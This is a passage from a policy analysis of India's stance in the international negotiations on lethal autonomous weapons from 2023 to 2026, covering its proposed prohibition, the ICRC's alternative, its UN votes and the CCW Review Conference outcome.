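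| Harop | No | No, mainly equipment and military sites | Outside |
| Harpy | Yes | No, radars | Outside |
| NewSpace swarm | No, according to army sources | Partly, since its software recognises people | Outside |
| Akashteer | Not documented | No, aircraft, drones and missiles | Outside |

The Harpy appears to meet India's definition of full autonomy, and the exclusion for weapons already in use does not cover it, because that exclusion applies only to systems with a human in or on the loop. But the prohibition would not apply, because the Harpy's designers built it to find radars rather than people, even though a strike may well kill a radar's crew. The second tier would not apply for the same reason, so India would not have to accept any new rules on the Harpy's use.

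Of the six weapons, only the Nagastra-1 might fall under the prohibition. It would do so only if its autonomous mode selected human targets without an operator, which no source establishes, if India conceded that a loitering munition is not an uncrewed vehicle, and if someone showed that the mode could not comply with IHL.

Because of that last condition, the prohibition adds almost nothing to existing law. India affirmed in the same paper that IHL applies fully to all weapons "of the past, present and future", so using any weapon in breach of IHL is already illegal. The proposed ban repeats this rule for a narrower group of weapons, those that cannot be used lawfully.

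The word "cannot" narrows the prohibition further. A gun that fires at anyone it detects might be lawful on a fenced strip that civilians cannot enter, at least if it could recognise a soldier who was surrendering. The prohibition would then not apply to the gun, because it could be used in compliance with IHL somewhere. Using the same gun in a village is already unlawful without the prohibition. A shared statement might still help, for example by giving a ministry's lawyers a text to cite when they review a purchase. But each state would apply the rules according to its own policies, so no outsider could overrule a ministry that cleared a doubtful weapon.

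### India's reasons and the Red Cross alternative

India's three main arguments for a narrow approach were that autonomy is a continuum whose meaning changes with the technology, that greater precision could reduce civilian deaths, and that states should not stigmatise a technology for fear of its misuse.

Autonomy does lie on a continuum, but India itself drew a line on it by defining full autonomy. The case for precision confuses hitting the aim point with choosing the right target. Solar claims that the improved Nagastra can hit within two metres of its aim point. That accuracy spares the people next door if the target is the right one, but it does not protect someone whom an operator or a program has mistaken for a fighter. Autonomy would have to improve the choice of target as well. The public accounts of May 2025 provide no evidence either way, because they give counts of radars and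 drones but not of mistaken targets.

In *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, Pradhan (2025) defends India's position on stigma by comparing autonomous weapons with lasers. The CCW prohibits blinding laser weapons but not lasers or smart optics, and she argues that states should likewise judge autonomous weapons by their effects. The comparison is a good answer to calls for banning military AI as such, but it does not support India's formula. The protocol on blinding lasers prohibits a specific type of weapon, one designed to blind people permanently, and does not simply forbid lasers that cannot comply with IHL. This suggests that states can ban a type of weapon without stigmatising the technology inside it.

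The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, wants a rule of that kind. It shares India's concern about handing life-and-death decisions to machines and the consequences for human dignity. India saw this as the main source of the legal and ethical problem and concluded that the rules should cover only weapons designed for use against humans. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit developing or using LAWS that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. Other LAWS could attack only objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning would not qualify as such an objective, because it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

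The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking IHL. Soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are in danger, as well as civilians. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. It presented its two rules as additions to existing law, so that the text under negotiation would not "merely restate" IHL.

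Most of the Indian systems would also pass the ICRC's stricter test. The Harpy attacks radars, and the ICRC lists military radars among its examples of permissible targets, although IAI's brochure does not explain how the seeker avoids civilian ones. The swarm would pass as long as an operator selects the targets. If the army ever let the drones attack people whom the software has recognised, the ICRC's rule would forbid it outright. India's would forbid it only if the swarm could not be used lawfully, and perhaps not even then, since the drones are uncrewed vehicles.

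Such a change might need only new software, and Madhavan points out that an autonomous attack can look identical to a manual one from outside, which is a problem for any rule on autonomous weapons. There is also a military reason to make the change, because jamming can cut the link to an operator. The Carnegie Endowment lists the ability to keep working in such conditions as one of the attractions of autonomy for India. Two days before India submitted its paper, PIB wrote that the future lay in "autonomous drones with AI-driven decision-making". The defence ministry has kept buying loitering munitions since. In August 2026 it awarded contracts worth Rs 1,577 crore to Tata Advanced Systems and Nibe, another Indian company, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian Army to get loitering munitions worth ₹1,577 crore* (2026).

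The ICRC's rule uses the phrase "presence, proximity or contact", which is also how the Ottawa Convention defines an anti-personnel mine. Pradhan notes that India has stayed out of that treaty because of its border with Pakistan. India might well object to the ICRC's rule for the same reason.

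## India's votes and the dispute over a binding treaty, 2023–2026

India's 2025 proposal covered the content of any rules on LAWS, and it had set out its view of their legal form a year earlier. On 4 March 2024 Anupam Ray, India's ambassador in Geneva, told the GGE that India favours legally binding instruments in arms control "as a matter of principle", but that for LAWS "much more work is required before meaningful negotiations can commence" (*Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2024). In the meantime, India could support a politically binding instrument based on the Guiding Principles, meaning a declaration or code that states promise to follow without legal obligation.

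Ray also said that armed forces appeared to be using weapons with autonomous features on an unprecedented scale, and that any discussion of bans had to take account of this "military reality". Supporters of a treaty cite the apparent use of such weapons in war as a reason to hurry. In a second statement under the same title (2024), on 26 August, he said that agreement on what LAWS are "must be the priority of this Group".

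### Four votes in New York

Since 2023, Austria and a group of co-sponsors have put a resolution on LAWS to the UN General Assembly each autumn. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on it before the full Assembly does. The resolutions are not binding, but they pass by majority, so no single state can block them as it can in Geneva.

On 1 November 2023 India was one of five states to vote against a draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* (2023). The resolution was modest, mainly requesting that the Secretary-General collect views on LAWS and write a report. Russia objected that the sponsors wanted to move the subject out of the GGE, according to the United Nations' official record, *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). India probably had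 a similar worry, since Ray warned four months later against "parallel sets of rules". But the United States also opposed a parallel process and still voted in favour because it thought the report could help the GGE.

India abstained on 5 November 2024. In its explanation of vote, a short statement made for the record, India (2024) called the GGE the appropriate forum and said that parallel mandates duplicated effort and resources, so it also abstained on operative paragraphs 7 and 9. It voted against two paragraphs of the preamble. One referred to international human rights law and international criminal law, which India considered outside the committee's subject. The other, in India's view, brought in "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement". India abstained again when the full Assembly adopted the resolution in December, as did others including China, Israel, Iran, Türkiye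 and Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024).

On 6 November 2025 India voted in favour. India (2025) acknowledged the co-sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns" and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. It abstained only on the human rights law paragraph, which it had opposed the year before.

| First Committee vote | For–against–abstaining | India | Main new request |
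|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Against | A report on states' views |
| 5 November 2024 | 161–3–13 | Abstained | Informal talks in New York in 2025 |
| 6 November 2025 | 156–5–8 | In favour | Complete the GGE's text "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 29 October 2026 | 163–5–9 | Not against; otherwise unknown | Move on to negotiating an instrument |

India's position and the text of the resolutions each moved towards the other, but in different years. The 2024 resolution went further than the one India had opposed. Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that it set up new talks in New York, the kind of parallel process India disliked. India softened its vote anyway, so the movement that year came from India. It may have seen less point in opposing a second resolution once the first had passed, though it did not give this as a reason.

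In 2025 the resolution's sponsors conceded more than India did. They dropped the New York talks, only encouraged "further exchanges" and supported the GGE's mandate, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The campaign was disappointed with the text, which it called "a modest approach". India made a small concession by voting for a resolution that mentioned future negotiation and noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument, but the resolution set no date for negotiations and left the work in Geneva.

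The resolution put to a vote on 29 October 2026 went further, calling on CCW parties to proceed to negotiations. The five votes against came from Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, and China abstained, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. India therefore did not vote against the resolution, but the accounts cited here do not establish whether it voted in favour, abstained or did not vote. It cannot be assumed to be among the 163 supporters.

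### The elements adopted in September 2026

In 2023 the CCW parties instructed the GGE to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). States could later use these elements in either a treaty or a political declaration. The group spent 30 days of formal meetings on them between 2024 and 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft, the "rolling text", at the second session of 2024 and revised it until the group finished. In September 2025, 42 states announced that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft, and a year later the number had passed 70.

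The group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the elements describe LAWS as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and that can kill. A system does not count if the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the specific target and the time. Under the elements, states should keep LAWS within a responsible chain of human command, set suitable limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine's output too readily.

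Several of India's positions appear in the text, though other states shared them and there is no evidence that India drafted these passages. The GGE's agreement on a description of LAWS met the priority Ray had set in August 2024. The elements keep responsibility with people, as the Guiding Principles do. They also allow people to exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", as Italy's delegate put it days later. This fits India's argument of September 2025 that decisions made during design and mission planning could be enough.

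The description of LAWS is less favourable to India. In its 2025 paper, India wanted rules only for weapons designed for use against humans. The elements cover systems that can kill, whether or not they were designed for that use. The Harpy would then count as a LAWS, since its crew does not choose which radar it attacks. India would be expected to limit the Harpy's targets, search area and flying time. These expectations are not binding, but they are stricter than anything India had proposed for such a weapon.

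Most of the criticism concerned what the group left out. The Red Cross noted that the group could not agree on specific prohibitions and largely reaffirmed the general rules of IHL. According to 日本時事新聞, a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support, but the final text omitted it. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Austria did not name them, so there is no basis for blaming India. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down".

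### India's request to "continue deliberations"

India responded the following week, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. The only full text of its statement is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record and contains obvious errors. According to the transcript, India's ambassador called the elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked the conference to endorse them. India wanted a new mandate that gave the group enough time "to continue deliberations in a structured and systematic manner". It also suggested that states use the meetings to compare how they were applying the elements and the Guiding Principles at home. The ambassador added that "parallel mandates or parallel set of rules must be avoided".

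Other delegations wanted more. Austria said that "another deliberative mandate" would not solve any of the outstanding issues, and South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political parts. Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days a year if it was only going to repeat itself. France could accept negotiations but was willing to compromise.

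India was closer to the United States, which wanted several more years of technical work, and to Russia, which wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". Unlike India, however, Russia also rejected any new restrictions on LAWS.

India's statement was weak because it did not specify what work remained. In 2024 Ray could cite the lack of a definition. By September 2026 the group had agreed on a description, and India's main argument for more time was that the technology was still changing rapidly. That will be just as true in 2028 or 2035, so it gives no basis for deciding when negotiations should begin. France and the United States did name unfinished subjects, such as when states should repeat the legal review of a weapon after modifying it. India also did not repeat Ray's offer of a politically binding instrument or his support in principle for binding ones.

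### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers. The parties never adopted an agenda. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

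The main proposals were far apart. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could update such a document more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states wanted the group to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. Countries of the Non-Aligned Movement, to which India belongs, submitted a paper calling for urgent work on a binding instrument. The published accounts do not record whether India supported that paper. If it did, it was asking for more than it had in September.

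In the early hours of 21 November, the CCW parties decided that the GGE would spend two years drafting an instrument and report to them in 2028. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and must again work by consensus. Its report will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference president, Julian Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

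There is no reliable public account of what India said at the conference. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed the weak result on opposition from large arms producers and named the United States and Russia. India may also have objected to the word "negotiate", but no published evidence shows that it did. The decision gave India most of what it had requested in September: more time, the same forum and consensus. It also went further, requiring the group to write the instrument itself and setting a date for its report. India will have to take a position on the legal form by 2028.

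### India's case against an early treaty

India's most serious argument is about security. Ray said that states "inhabit differing security realities", and the September 2026 statement used almost the same words. India has land borders with China and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, and fought Pakistan in May 2025. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. If India joined and China stayed out, the protocol would restrict Indian commanders but not their opponents across the Himalayan border.

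This concern is realistic because China abstained in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Even if China joined, India would find it hard to verify that Chinese weapons were under human control. The argument is weaker for Pakistan, which neither opposed nor abstained on the 2023 and 2024 resolutions.

An agreement between India and Pakistan alone would not solve the problem either, because it would leave out China, India's larger neighbour. In November 2026 India and Israel cast the only votes against a Pakistani-backed resolution on regional arms control, which passed by 180 to 2, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). Webindia123's *India, Israel vote against Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolution* (2026) reported that India voted no because its security concerns cannot be confined to the region.

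The second argument is about development. Ray told the GGE in August 2024 that emerging technologies reduce poverty and improve lives, especially in developing countries. The same processors, cameras and software can go into a crop-spraying drone or a loitering munition. India imports its graphics processors, so it has reason to fear that suppliers would use a broad treaty to justify new export controls. This is a good argument for drafting a treaty narrowly and protecting civilian uses explicitly, but a weak one against having a treaty, because a rule about how armed forces select human targets need not restrict processor sales.

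India also wants the major military powers to help write the rules, and the CCW includes the United States, Russia and China. A treaty negotiated elsewhere might be more ambitious but include none of them. But many supporters of a treaty also prefer the CCW. South Africa called for negotiations and, in the same statement, warned against moving the subject to another forum. Preferring the CCW is therefore no reason to delay a binding protocol within it.

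States have also discussed military AI at a separate series of summits on responsible use, which SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, calls REAIM. The third took place in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). The sources cited here do not show whether India endorsed that summit's declaration or the earlier ones.

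### Landmines and the Arms Trade Treaty

India's record on landmines suggests what kind of agreement it might accept on autonomous weapons. It abstains on the yearly resolution supporting the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines. India says it supports "a world free of anti-personnel landmines" but needs affordable alternatives for the same defensive job, and it cites the needs of states with long borders. In 2023 the resolution passed by 161 to 1, with 16 abstentions. Pakistan, Israel, South Korea and the United States also abstained.

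India is a party to the CCW's Amended Protocol II, a binding agreement that restricts mines without banning them. India reports that it has stopped producing undetectable mines and has made its existing ones detectable. It also observes a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines.

India takes much the same approach to the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. It abstains on the annual resolution, says that its own export controls already meet the treaty's objectives and keeps joining "under review". In both cases India relies on national policy and avoids a commitment that might limit its choices in a crisis. A CCW protocol that regulated LAWS and left the details to national authorities would fit this pattern, but a ban on anti-personnel LAWS would not.

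India does, however, support negotiating a binding instrument to prevent an arms race in outer space. The foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, reiterated that support in February 2026, according to The Tribune's *Preserving strategic stability remains vital* (2026). Space technology also has both civilian and military uses and is changing quickly. If dual use and rapid change do not make negotiations on space premature, India needs to explain why they do for LAWS.

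### The dispute over consensus

Supporters of a treaty answer that consensus lets a few states block rules that most want, and the events of 2026 are good evidence for this. One state stopped the conference from adopting an agenda, and a few delegations removed passages from the elements in the final week. About three weeks after 163 states had voted to move on to negotiations, the CCW could not agree to use the word "negotiations". Supporters also question the motives of the reluctant states. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) named India, China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as heavy investors in military AI. That shows India has an interest in delay, though its argument may still be sound.

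Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed to a way around a deadlock that stays within the CCW, and Panama identified the provision as Article 8. Article 8 lets any party propose a new protocol and lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider it. States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did to ban landmines.

India objects that such a process would produce competing sets of rules. Ray compared it to the splitting of the internet and trade into separate blocs, and said it would further weaken the multilateral system. He wanted common ground that "takes into account the concerns of all". A treaty without the main producers would do little to restrain the weapons India is most likely to face, though supporters can reply that waiting for those producers has not restrained the weapons either.

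This answer works better against a treaty negotiated outside the CCW than against negotiations inside it. In the GGE, India would keep its veto over the text and could still decline to join the resulting protocol. Its main risk would be that other states took an unfinished draft elsewhere and adopted it by majority vote. The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent. Cuba complained in the First Committee in 2023 that states had adopted it through "a premature vote", before the negotiations were complete. India has not cited that case in its statements on LAWS, but it would explain why India persistently objects to parallel mandates while accepting more work in Geneva.
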